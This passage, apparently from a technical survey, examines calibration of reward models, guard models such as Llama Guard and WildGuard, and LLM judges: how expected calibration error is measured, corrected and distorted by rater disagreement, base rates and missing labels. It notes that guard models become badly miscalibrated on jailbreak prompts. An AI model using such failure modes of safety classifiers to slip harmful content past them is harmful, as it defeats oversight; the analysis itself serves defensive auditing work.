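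The ranking of models by ECE most closely matched their ranking by accuracy in two of the benchmark's categories, Safety and Focus (which tests whether a response stays on topic). The match was weakest for Math and for Precise IF, which tests whether a response obeys exact instructions. The paper suggests that correctness is more gradual in safety, while a small slip can ruin a mathematical answer. This comparison measures how well a category's accuracy predicts a model's ECE, so it does not establish that reward models give worse probabilities for mathematics than for safety.

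The paper's main contribution is a hierarchy of calibration for rankings. The strictest level, full-rank calibration, requires that whenever a model assigns a given set of probabilities to all possible rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. A model that meets this standard is also calibrated for pairs and for the top response, but a model can be calibrated for both without meeting it. Suppose half of all raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so a reward model that gives all three the same score has calibrated pair probabilities. But it also gives B a one-third chance of being the best, even though no rater puts B first.

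A related problem appeared in the paper's tests on rankings of films and political parties. A method that used a separate classifier for each pair was well calibrated on pairs, but fitting Plackett-Luce scores to its probabilities made calibration poor. An auditor of a system that picks the best of several responses should therefore test the probability of being best directly, even if the pair probabilities have passed a calibration test.

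### Ratings of single responses

Calibration can also be tested on single responses instead of comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads the probability of each rating from the model's next-token probabilities. To test calibration, the paper grouped the ratings into bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9), and checked them against a quality label for each response that GPT-4o and humans had verified.

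On RewardBench, the baseline language model Qwen-2.5-32B had an ECE of 26.7%. Training it on preferences with the new method reduced this to 10.6%, and adding quality labels reduced it to 5.2%. The version trained with quality labels had an advantage because those labels used the same three quality levels as the test. The baseline is also a poor substitute for a conventional reward model, so the drop from 26.7% is only weak evidence of how the method compares with Bradley-Terry.

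The quality labels did not improve accuracy on RewardBench's usual test of picking the better response. The model with 10.6% calibration error scored 91.3%, while the model with 5.2% calibration error scored 88.9%. A developer who only needs to rank responses might reasonably prefer the worse-calibrated model.

### Guard models in 2024

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on twelve datasets. They used each dataset's safe or unsafe labels as ground truth and computed ECE from the model's confidence in its predicted class, with 15 bins. The models are old now, but the study shows in detail how much a guard model's ECE depends on the test set.

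Average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard across seven sets of prompts, and from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier across four sets of responses. Several guards, including WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard, gave most of their verdicts on one test set with over 90% confidence.

ECE varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts, while WildGuard had 33.8% on OpenAI's dataset and 6.3% on HarmBench. All 239 HarmBench prompts are unsafe, compared with 31% of OpenAI's. When a guard is nearly always confident, its ECE on an all-unsafe set is close to the share of prompts it misses. A guard that called every prompt unsafe with certainty would have an ECE of zero on such a set.

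Datasets also differ in their policies. HarmBench, for example, counts some copyright violations as unsafe, so a guard model whose policy leaves out copyright would be marked wrong even when it applied that policy correctly. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring only the safe-or-unsafe verdict and ignoring the category. They excluded Google's ShieldGemma models because those check one policy at a time.

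### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar responses

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. On a set of such prompts from HarmBench, the six guards that can classify prompts had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 34.9% and 69.3%, averaging 51%. When the same guards classified the responses to those prompts, their average ECE was 20%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the prompts more than they change the responses.

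WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts (F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts found with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) but an ECE of 34.9%, which the study highlights as a warning about WildGuard's reliability. If the study calculated both figures on the same data and with the same definitions, most of the ECE must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so underconfidence must account for at least 21 of the 35 points.

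Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's responses generalise badly to others. That is plausible, but some of the variation is noise, because the ten groups contained only 33 to 69 responses each, spread over 15 bins. Even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an average gap of 0.42 in a bin with a single response at 0.7 confidence.

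One likely cause of poorly calibrated probabilities for responses is that they depend largely on the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues kept the prompt but replaced the response with a blank space, which can't break any policy. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the prompt was safe and 16.4% when it was unsafe.

### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, moves probabilities symmetrically towards or away from 0.5 and never changes the verdict. It can therefore correct general over- or underconfidence, but not a guard model whose probabilities of "unsafe" are consistently too high.

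Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 labelled prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident. On prompts, no guard's average changed by more than 2.2 points. On WildGuardMix, a temperature fitted on 100 examples from that dataset's training data worked better than the one from XSTest.

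Contextual calibration needs no labels. The auditor gives the safety classifier a blank input, divides each verdict's probability on a real input by its probability on the blank one, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The method assumes that a neutral input should get 0.5 for each verdict. This is doubtful for a safety classifier, since a blank prompt is harmless and a good classifier should call it safe.

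WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. After contextual calibration, a prompt to which it had given a 1% probability of harm gets

$$\frac{0.01/0.005}{0.01/0.005 + 0.99/0.995} \approx 0.67,$$

and the verdict flips to "unsafe".

Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that the method lowered average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, and they recommend it for prompts when no labels are available. Two of their seven prompt sets, however, contain only unsafe prompts, and there a push towards "unsafe" looks like an improvement. Averaging their results over the other five sets changes the conclusion:

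| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt | Average ECE on all seven sets, before and after | Average ECE on the five sets with both classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5% → 25.8% | 19.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9% → 20.0% | 20.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1% → 15.4% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 22.7% → 21.7% | 19.7% → 15.2% |
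| Aegis Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 22.0% → 21.8% | 15.5% → 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4% → 24.1% | 18.1% → 33.7% |

On the five mixed sets, contextual calibration helped only two guards. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two all-unsafe sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. When the guards classified responses, the method raised average ECE for seven of the nine, including MD-Judge, whose average rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

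Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which uses the guard's average output on unlabelled test data in place of its output on a blank input. This pulls the verdicts towards an even split between safe and unsafe, which is badly wrong for a set that is entirely unsafe. Average ECE on prompts rose for all six guards.

### LLaDA-Guard and the share of unsafe prompts

In September 2026, *Safety Reconstructed* reported an ECE, measured against benchmark labels, of 8.75% for its guard model, LLaDA-Guard, and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides the text under review and estimates how probable that text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, rather than predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe". The score $s$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and $\sigma(s)$ is the probability of harm.

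The paper argues that guards trained to predict one word learn shortcuts and become overconfident. In its example, guards other than LLaDA-Guard reacted strongly to the phrase "credit card details", and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse their verdict. LLaDA-Guard also had the best average F1 on the held-out benchmarks and made fewer confident mistakes, so it did not lower its ECE by making vaguer, less accurate predictions.

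Label errors alone could produce an ECE of this size. If a guard were always right and 99% confident, but 10% of the benchmark's labels were wrong, it would agree with the labels 90% of the time and have an ECE of 9%. The comparison with Qwen3Guard is more informative than either value alone, provided that both models were scored against the same labels and the label errors did not benefit one model more than the other.

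The formula $\sigma(s)$ is correct only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. LLaDA-Guard's training data met that condition, with 20,000 examples of each. Real traffic is unlikely to. An output of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as probable if unsafe as if safe. If only 1% of prompts are unsafe, the probability of harm is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.01}{9 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.08.$$

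Like LLaDA-Guard, any guard whose probabilities are right for a test set that is half unsafe will overstate the risk when unsafe prompts are rare, even if the unsafe prompts look the same in both settings. A developer who knows the true share of unsafe prompts can correct the probabilities with the same formula, but estimating that share requires labels or a further assumption.

Measuring ECE on real traffic might not reveal the error. Suppose a guard scores 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It gives 200 prompts a 0.9 probability of harm, but only 80 of those are harmful. The guard overstates the risk of those 200 prompts by 0.5, but they make up only 2% of the traffic. If its probabilities for the other 9,800 prompts are accurate, the total ECE is only 1%. An auditor therefore needs to measure calibration separately among the prompts near or above the blocking threshold.

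## What should the probability match when raters disagree?

Benchmarks usually store one label per item, even when several people voted on it and disagreed. One view of that disagreement is that each item has a correct answer and raters who vote against it are mistaken. The votes are then evidence about the answer, and the model's probability should be the chance that a given label is correct. The other view is that people differ in what they prefer or find harmful, so the probability should match the rater distribution, the share of raters who choose each label.

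Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B, and seven prefer A. If one response is truly better, each rater independently identifies it 70% of the time, and both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, then the odds that A is better are $(0.7/0.3)^{7-3}$, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. If the raters instead have different tastes, the best estimate of the probability that another rater prefers A is 0.7. Most datasets keep the majority label, which treats the preference for A as certain.

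The choice can reverse an audit. Take a large set of pairs in which 70% of raters prefer A every time, and two reward models:

| Probability the model gives A | Error against majority labels | Error against the rater distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

An auditor using majority labels would call the first model badly underconfident. Multiplying its reward gaps by 5.4 would remove the apparent underconfidence and turn it into the second model.

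### The perfect predictor that fails

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues against measuring calibration against majority labels when raters disagree. It considers an oracle, a classifier that outputs the exact vote shares for every item. A sensible measure should score this oracle as perfectly calibrated. But its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, while its confidence is lower wherever raters disagree. ECE treats this gap between accuracy and confidence as calibration error.

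This was tested on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The oracle had the worst ECE, 0.25, even though it is the perfect predictor. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had an ECE of 0.14, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.03. The effect is unusually large here because the dataset's creators picked sentences on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed. The oracle's ECE equals 1 minus the average majority share, so it would be 0.05 on data where an average of 95% of raters agree.

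Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare the model with the votes item by item:

- DistCE is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. With two labels, it is the gap between the model's probability and the share.
- EntCE is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. It is positive if the model is less decided than the raters.
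- RankCS is the proportion of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order as the raters.

If 70% of raters prefer A and the model gives A a probability of 0.3, EntCE is zero because the two distributions have the same entropy. But DistCE is 0.4, and the model ranks A below the alternative even though most raters prefer A.

Temperature scaling looked much less effective on these measures. RoBERTa's average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before had almost exactly the right probabilities. RankCS stayed at 0.62, because temperature scaling never reorders the labels.

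However, DistCE counts lack of discrimination as well as miscalibration, so a DistCE of 0.22 is not all calibration error. If raters split 90 to 10 on half of a group of pairs and evenly on the other half, a reward model that outputs 0.7 for every pair is calibrated but has a DistCE of 0.2.

DistCE also needs many votes per item. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, which is true only if the votes give the rater distribution exactly. With a single vote, DistCE is the absolute error, which is not a proper score. This is a minor problem in ChaosNLI, with its 100 votes per item, but few safety datasets have close to that many.

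### Fitting a temperature to majority labels

Changing the labels can make ECE usable when raters disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) draws one random vote for each item, computes ECE against those votes, and averages the result over 100 draws. The oracle's ECE is then close to zero, apart from sampling noise.

Majority labels also do damage when developers use them to correct a model. Suppose a reward model is 90% confident in its choice on every pair, its choice matches the majority on 95% of pairs, and 30% of raters dissent on each pair. Against majority labels the model is underconfident, so temperature scaling raises its confidence to 0.95. But a randomly chosen rater agrees with the model only

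$$0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 68\%$$

of the time. Majority labels give a temperature of 0.75, and random votes give 2.9. The temperature fitted to majority labels depends on how often the model disagrees with the majority, while the raters' own disagreement has no effect on it. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the bias always goes this way when the model's confidence on disputed items exceeds the majority's share.

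A toy dataset from Tao and colleagues shows how an audit against majority labels can miss miscalibration against the rater distribution. The dataset has three clusters of points. Raters agree on the outer two and split 70 to 30 on the middle one, where the majority label is always the same. Tao and colleagues trained a small network on majority labels, then used more majority labels to fit a temperature, which came out at 0.62. ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against the rater distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard correction methods gave similar results.

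On real data the bias was milder. Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, with about 51 votes per image, and ChaosNLI:

| ECE against the rater distribution | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H | RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Temperature fitted to all votes | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| Temperature fitted to one random vote per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |

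Both models were overconfident even against majority labels, so the usual correction lowered their confidence, but not by enough. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better. One with a full matrix of parameters left an ECE of 11.55% on ChaosNLI, which suggests that the problem was the majority labels rather than the correction method.

For developers who have only majority labels, Tao and colleagues offer a substitute. They calculate the average probability that the model gives to classes other than the majority label, take that much probability away from each label, spread it evenly over all classes, and fit the temperature to the result. This reduced ECE on ChaosNLI to 4.16%. The method assumes that this average roughly matches the average share of raters who disagree with the majority, which majority labels can't confirm. If a guard model always agreed with the majority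 at 99% confidence, the average would be 1%, even if 30% of raters dissented on every prompt.

### Why one vote per item can be enough

The last row of the table shows that one vote per item can be enough to fit a temperature, even though a single vote reveals almost nothing about how raters split on that item. Log loss is strictly proper, so the expected loss on a random vote is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the raters' true shares. Using one vote per item instead of fifty makes the average loss noisier but doesn't change where the expected loss is lowest. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so 5,000 single votes determine it well. On CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature averaged 3.17 and varied by about 0.04 between draws, compared with 3.18 when fitted to all the votes.

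As in training, the vote must come from a randomly chosen rater, because a majority label has already discarded the dissenting votes.

### Matching a population's preferences

A single set of Bradley-Terry scores cannot fit every combination of splits. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a weighted set of them. Each model in the set casts its whole weight for the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weight behind a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. With $\hat p$ for the weight and $p^*$ for the share, the set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

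$$E\bigl[(\hat p - p^*)^2\bigr] \le \varepsilon.$$

In the earlier case where 90% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 10% rank them in reverse, two reward models with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit all three pairs exactly.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a set needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ models. The reason is much the same as in opinion polling. With a reward model for each of $k$ randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair would be $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 models would bring it to at most 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known. In practice, Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time and train each on the remaining error.

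On four preference datasets, sets of only two to four models had a lower squared error than is possible for any single reward model that always votes for one response. This is a low bar, because on a pair that splits 70 to 30 such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.7 has none. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the sets match rater shares any better than an ordinary reward model trained on individual votes.

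LLM judges can also learn to state a share directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to write down the probability that a rater would prefer the second of two responses, and compared two ways to spend 50,000 labels. One was to label 5,000 prompts ten times each and fine-tune the judge to output the average vote. The other was to label 50,000 prompts once each and use reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the Brier score or log loss. Both are proper, so single votes are enough to reward the judge for stating the true share. The test used 1,000 prompts with ten labels each:

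| Squared error against the vote share | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, probability from logits | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| 5,000 prompts, ten labels each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 50,000 prompts, one label each, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| 50,000 prompts, one label each, log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Li and colleagues conclude that single labels on more prompts are the better use of a budget. The results with the Brier rewards support this, but the log reward did slightly worse than the ten-label method on Qwen. The comparison changes both the training method and the labels, so it can't separate their effects.

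Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on Gemma, at 8.3% compared with 8.8% for the Brier reward. But the paper's calibration measures probably use majority labels, so ECE may be a poor measure of how closely the probabilities match rater shares. If the paper had scored its models against individual votes, each model's Brier score would exceed its squared error against rater shares by the same amount, but the excess ranges from 0.018 to 0.039 on Gemma.

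The larger problem is that all the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from people. Li and colleagues prompted it with a randomly chosen persona each time, so the judges learned one language model's simulation of how a population would vote. The only check against people used PandaLM, a benchmark with three expert votes per item, and measured how often the judges agreed with the majority. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but this does not test whether a predicted probability of 0.7 means that 70% of people would vote that way.

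Some evidence suggests that model-generated shares can be far off. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six human annotations each for images made by blending two handwritten digits. The original label distributions came from an image classifier, whose top label differed from the human majority on about a third of the images. Gemini is far more capable and has a different task, so the size of that mismatch doesn't carry over, but it is a good reason to compare simulated raters with real ones before using the simulated ones in an audit.

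### Cyberbullying and five raters

Raters can be much more divided about harmful content than a 70 to 30 split. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (*Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, 2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five raters had judged to be cyberbullying. All five raters chose the same severity (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of them. This figure understates the disagreement because the study excluded another 1,757 comments on which no single severity had the most votes.

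Bisharat and colleagues trained a model on majority labels and measured how far its probabilities were from the vote shares, before and after various corrections:

| Model | Brier score against vote shares |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no correction | 0.294 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| Twelve-parameter correction fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
| Trained on vote shares, with the same correction | 0.137 |
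| Perfect knowledge of the rater distribution | 0.069 |

The last figure is above zero because five votes are only a sample, and even a perfect model can't predict which raters will be in it.

Majority labels worked much better here than in the toy dataset of Tao and colleagues. A temperature fitted to them closed half the gap between the uncorrected model and the perfect one. Even a biased correction helped because this model was badly overconfident, whereas the toy network had been underconfident against majority labels. On two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse of chatbots, the correction fitted to vote shares did not improve on temperature scaling. These results suggest that majority labels can remove gross overconfidence, but that random votes are needed to measure how much remains.

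Bisharat and colleagues also confirm that one vote per comment can be enough to fit a correction. Their twelve-parameter correction reached a Brier score of 0.146 with either one vote or all five.

The corrected probabilities are still poor guides to individual comments. The model's uncertainty detected disputed comments with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and correction barely changed this. A moderator who sees "60% moderate, 40% severe" can't conclude that raters would split that way on that comment. Training on vote shares brought no clear benefit on the 487 severe comments, which matter most for safety.

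### Whose votes count

The share of raters who find a comment toxic depends on who the raters are. Suppose 80% of a company's raters come from a group in which 30% find a comment toxic, and the rest come from a group in which 80% do. Overall, 40% of the raters find it toxic. If the two groups are equally common among readers of the company's site, 55% of readers find it toxic. A classifier that outputs 0.40 matches the raters but is 0.15 too low for the readers. An auditor who knows each rater's group can correct for this by reweighting the votes to reflect the mix of readers, provided that raters in each group judge comments much as readers in that group do.

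Two groups can have similar average labels and still disagree on many items. In the irony dataset, men labelled 32% of items ironic and women 30%, yet their majority verdicts differed on 26% of items. Bisharat and colleagues found that a model trained on vote shares matched both groups better than a corrected model trained on majority labels. But the gap between the groups barely changed. The Brier score was 0.037 worse for women with the majority-trained model and 0.038 worse with the vote-share model. A model that gives one probability per item cannot match both groups when their vote shares on that item differ. Part of the gap may also be sampling noise, which is larger for a group with fewer or more divided votes.

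In *PEBS*, Raj objects that fitting one correction to thousands of annotators produces an average rater "who is nobody in particular". Some raters often use the top of a scale and others rarely do, so part of their apparent disagreement comes from how they use the scale rather than from different views of the response. Raj instead fits a separate correction for each rater and pulls it towards the population average, which matters most for raters with few ratings. This reduced prediction error by 8.6% on PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, and by 9.7% on ratings of harm. The method needs rater identities, which many datasets do not keep.

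For some questions, no population is the right target. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than one that mirrors public opinion. The available raters may also be the wrong people to ask. The raters in the cyberbullying study were crowd workers, not professional moderators or the people targeted by the comments.

### How many votes an item needs

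To measure ECE on a fixed budget, an auditor should collect one random vote on as many items as possible. In the earlier group, half the pairs split 90 to 10 and half split evenly, so the overall frequency is 70%. With a budget of 1,000 votes, one vote on each of 1,000 pairs estimates that frequency with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Ten votes on each of 100 pairs give a standard error of 2.4 points, because the mix of the two kinds of pair varies more in a smaller sample.

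Claims about single items need far more raters per item. If 70% of the population prefers a response, the share among five raters has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and with 100 raters the standard error is still nearly 5. This sampling noise also adds the same constant to every model's measured squared error, as Halpern and colleagues show, unless the auditor subtracts it with a correction like that of Mimori and colleagues. For pairs on which the population splits 70 to 30, with four raters each, the constant is $0.21/4$, or about 0.05.

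In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) found no hate-speech dataset with more than five votes per post, and a model they trained on soft labels from such votes still gave high confidence to many disputed posts. They computed the soft labels by applying a softmax to the vote counts, which turns a two-to-one vote into 0.73 instead of the plain vote share of 0.67. An auditor who reuses published soft labels should check the formula used to compute them.

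Sorting items by how much the raters agreed can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If 70% of the population would call a comment moderate, five random raters will all do so 17% of the time. A model that outputs 0.7 for every such comment matches the population, but it looks underconfident by 0.3 on the unanimous ones. Bisharat and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous comments and 0.06 to 0.07 on those that split three to two. They attribute the difference to models rarely making near-certain predictions, but sorting by agreement probably accounts for some of it.

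### When a written policy makes the majority wrong

When the target is a written policy, most raters can be wrong. Suppose a policy bans working instructions for picking locks, even in fiction. Seven out of ten raters pass a short story that contains such instructions because they forgot the clause about fiction. A guard that gives the story a 0.3 probability of being unsafe matches the raters' split exactly but misses a clear violation. The majority label, "safe", is also wrong.

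It is harder to tell how much disagreement a policy should have settled. Because raters in the cyberbullying study worked from a written rubric, Bisharat and colleagues infer that the remaining disagreement comes from the subjectivity of the task rather than vague instructions. The evidence for this is thin, since the rubric gave one example comment for each severity level, which leaves most of the boundary between mild and moderate undefined. The study also kept the votes of unreliable workers, on the grounds that filtering them would impose a view about whose judgments are valid, so some of the disagreement may be carelessness.

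An auditor can test whether disagreement comes from rater error or from the policy itself by showing raters the relevant clause for a sample of cases and asking them to vote again. If they now agree, the earlier dissent was error, and the audit should use the corrected label. If they still split, the policy does not determine the answer. The policy's owner can then make a ruling, which creates a correct answer, or leave such cases to reviewers. If the owner leaves them to reviewers, the probability should match the share of trained reviewers who would find a violation.

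## Can calibration be measured with no labels at all?

Measuring calibration requires comparing a model's predictions with outcomes, and an auditor without labels has only the predictions. No amount of computation or unlabelled data can replace the missing outcomes. Several common checks that use no labels either measure something other than calibration or assume that the model is already calibrated.

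### Two worlds with the same evidence

Suppose a guard model gives each of 1,000 prompts a 0.9 probability of being harmful. The guard is perfectly calibrated on this group if 900 of the prompts are harmful, but its calibration error is 0.30 if only 600 are. The prompts can be identical in both cases. For example, 300 of them might ask how to pick a lock, and a policy that bans "help with burglary" could reasonably be read as either covering or not covering those requests.

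The guard produces the same scores, hidden states and written explanations in both worlds, so any procedure that uses no labels must return the same estimate $v$ of the calibration error in both. This estimate is off by $|v|$ in the first world and $|v - 0.30|$ in the second. These two errors add up to at least 0.30, so one of them is at least 0.15. Adding randomness to the procedure doesn't help, because the same limit applies to its expected error. Another million prompts scored 0.9 wouldn't help either, because the uncertainty doesn't come from a small sample.

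An auditor who reads the prompts and decides which ones break the policy can tell the worlds apart, but those decisions are labels.

### The general theorem

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, states the argument as a theorem. Let $p$ be a model's confidence in its verdict and $\eta(p)$ the frequency with which verdicts at that confidence are correct. The calibration gap is $\Delta(p) = \eta(p) - p$, and the ECE is the average of $|\Delta(p)|$ over the model's predictions. The theorem assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence:

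$$|\Delta(p_1) - \Delta(p_2)| \le L\,|p_1 - p_2|.$$

With $L = 1$, for example, a model that is calibrated at 0.90 can be off by at most 0.01 at 0.91. The auditor's estimator $V$ may use the inputs, the confidences and any other signal derived from the model, but no true labels. The theorem then says that

$$\sup_{\Delta} E\,|V - \text{ECE}(\Delta)| \ge \frac{\min(L, 1)}{2}.$$

For $L \ge 1$, every label-free estimator would be off by at least 0.5 for some pattern of gaps, however many prompts it used.

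The published proof needs a small correction. It compares a gap of zero with a constant gap of $\min(L,1)$, but a gap of 1 at a confidence of 0.9 would mean that verdicts were right 190% of the time. The argument still works if every verdict is wrong in the second case. The gap at confidence $p$ is then $-p$, which satisfies the smoothness assumption for $L \ge 1$, and the ECE equals the average confidence. A label-free estimator must therefore be off by at least half the average confidence in one of the two cases, or 0.45 for a guard that is always 90% confident.

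Smoothness helps the auditor little, because a model can be overconfident by the same amount at every score. Wang also considers an auditor with full access to the model's weights. This access helps only if it restricts the possible gaps to a family with a few unknown parameters. Even if the auditor knew that the only fault was a wrong temperature, they would still need labels to estimate that one parameter.

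### What a worst-case theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a label-free method guaranteed to work for every model, but it does not show that label-free methods usually fail. An auditor who knows that similar guards on similar traffic have had ECEs between 5% and 15% can guess 10%, and will often be within five points. That guess relies on labels someone collected earlier. Wang's claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration is too strong if it means that an auditor with background knowledge can learn nothing.

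Wang also tested self-evaluation on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, with three language models. Each model's confidence was the probability of its preferred answer, normalised over the four answer letters. Wang grouped the questions by confidence and checked whether confidence predicted accuracy and the size of the calibration gap. The rank correlation with accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.95 and was significant for all three models. The correlation with gap size was between 0.39 and 0.53 and was not significant for two of them.

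This is weak evidence that confidence is uninformative about the gap, because correlations of 0.39 to 0.53 are not close to zero and the test compares a few bins rather than thousands of questions. One of the paper's other MMLU results, a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, is what a test on three bins would produce. The theorem does not depend on this experiment, since the two-world argument holds whatever the correlations are.

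### Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. The same MMLU experiment shows how far off this estimate can be when the model is not calibrated:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 84.0% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 98% | 83.5% | 14.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99% | 72.7% | 26.2% |

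Average confidence overstated the accuracy of all three models and was highest for the least accurate one. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore calibrates the confidences on labelled validation data before averaging them on new data. This works if the correction still holds on the new data, which can't be checked from the new confidences alone.

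In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of those examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of new examples above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on the new data. On image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, so estimates without new labels can work well in practice. If a guard's estimated accuracy were 80% and its average confidence 92%, the ECE of its confidence would be at least 12%, provided the accuracy estimate was right.

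*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies the averaging idea to the safety classifiers Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver. Small models trained on each classifier's hidden states predict the probability that a verdict conflicts with the deployer's policy. The average of these probabilities estimates the classifier's error rate, as long as they are calibrated on current traffic. The probabilities had an ECE of 1.1% to 1.4% on held-out data, but this measures calibration to the labels of an LLM judge, GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels only 92% to 93% of the time.

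Such estimates can still show that something has changed. In a simulation with Llama-Guard-3, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added prompts and responses from ten categories of harm that they had left out of training. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material reached about 11.5% of traffic. After an alarm, the deployer labels new examples to repair the system.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that confidence-based estimates break when the relation between inputs and correct labels changes, because the model may stay confident in verdicts that are now wrong. For example, if the policy's owner rules that lock-picking questions count as help with burglary, the correct labels for those questions change, but a guard that isn't updated with the ruling produces the same scores as before.

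### Repeated sampling and LLM judges

Asking a guard model for its verdict many times does not test its calibration either. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and the auditor samples 100 verdicts, about 90 will be "unsafe" whether or not that probability is calibrated. Sampling is useful for a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, since a single run may not show how often it would reach the same verdict. But sampling only estimates the model's prediction, which the auditor must still compare with the truth.

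Using the guard's most likely verdicts as labels is no better. The guard then appears to be right every time, so a guard that is always 90% confident appears underconfident by 0.10, whether 900 or 600 of the prompts are harmful.

An LLM judge receives the same prompts in both worlds, so it gives the same answers. If it calls 900 of the 1,000 prompts harmful, either the guard is calibrated or the judge is wrong about at least 300 of them. Wang concludes that the theorem applies to judges however capable they are, which is correct when the auditor assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy. But if the auditor knows that the judge is right about at least 95% of these prompts, then between 850 and 950 are harmful, and the guard's calibration error is at most 0.05. The auditor would usually need labels to know the judge is that accurate.

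### Agreement between separately trained copies

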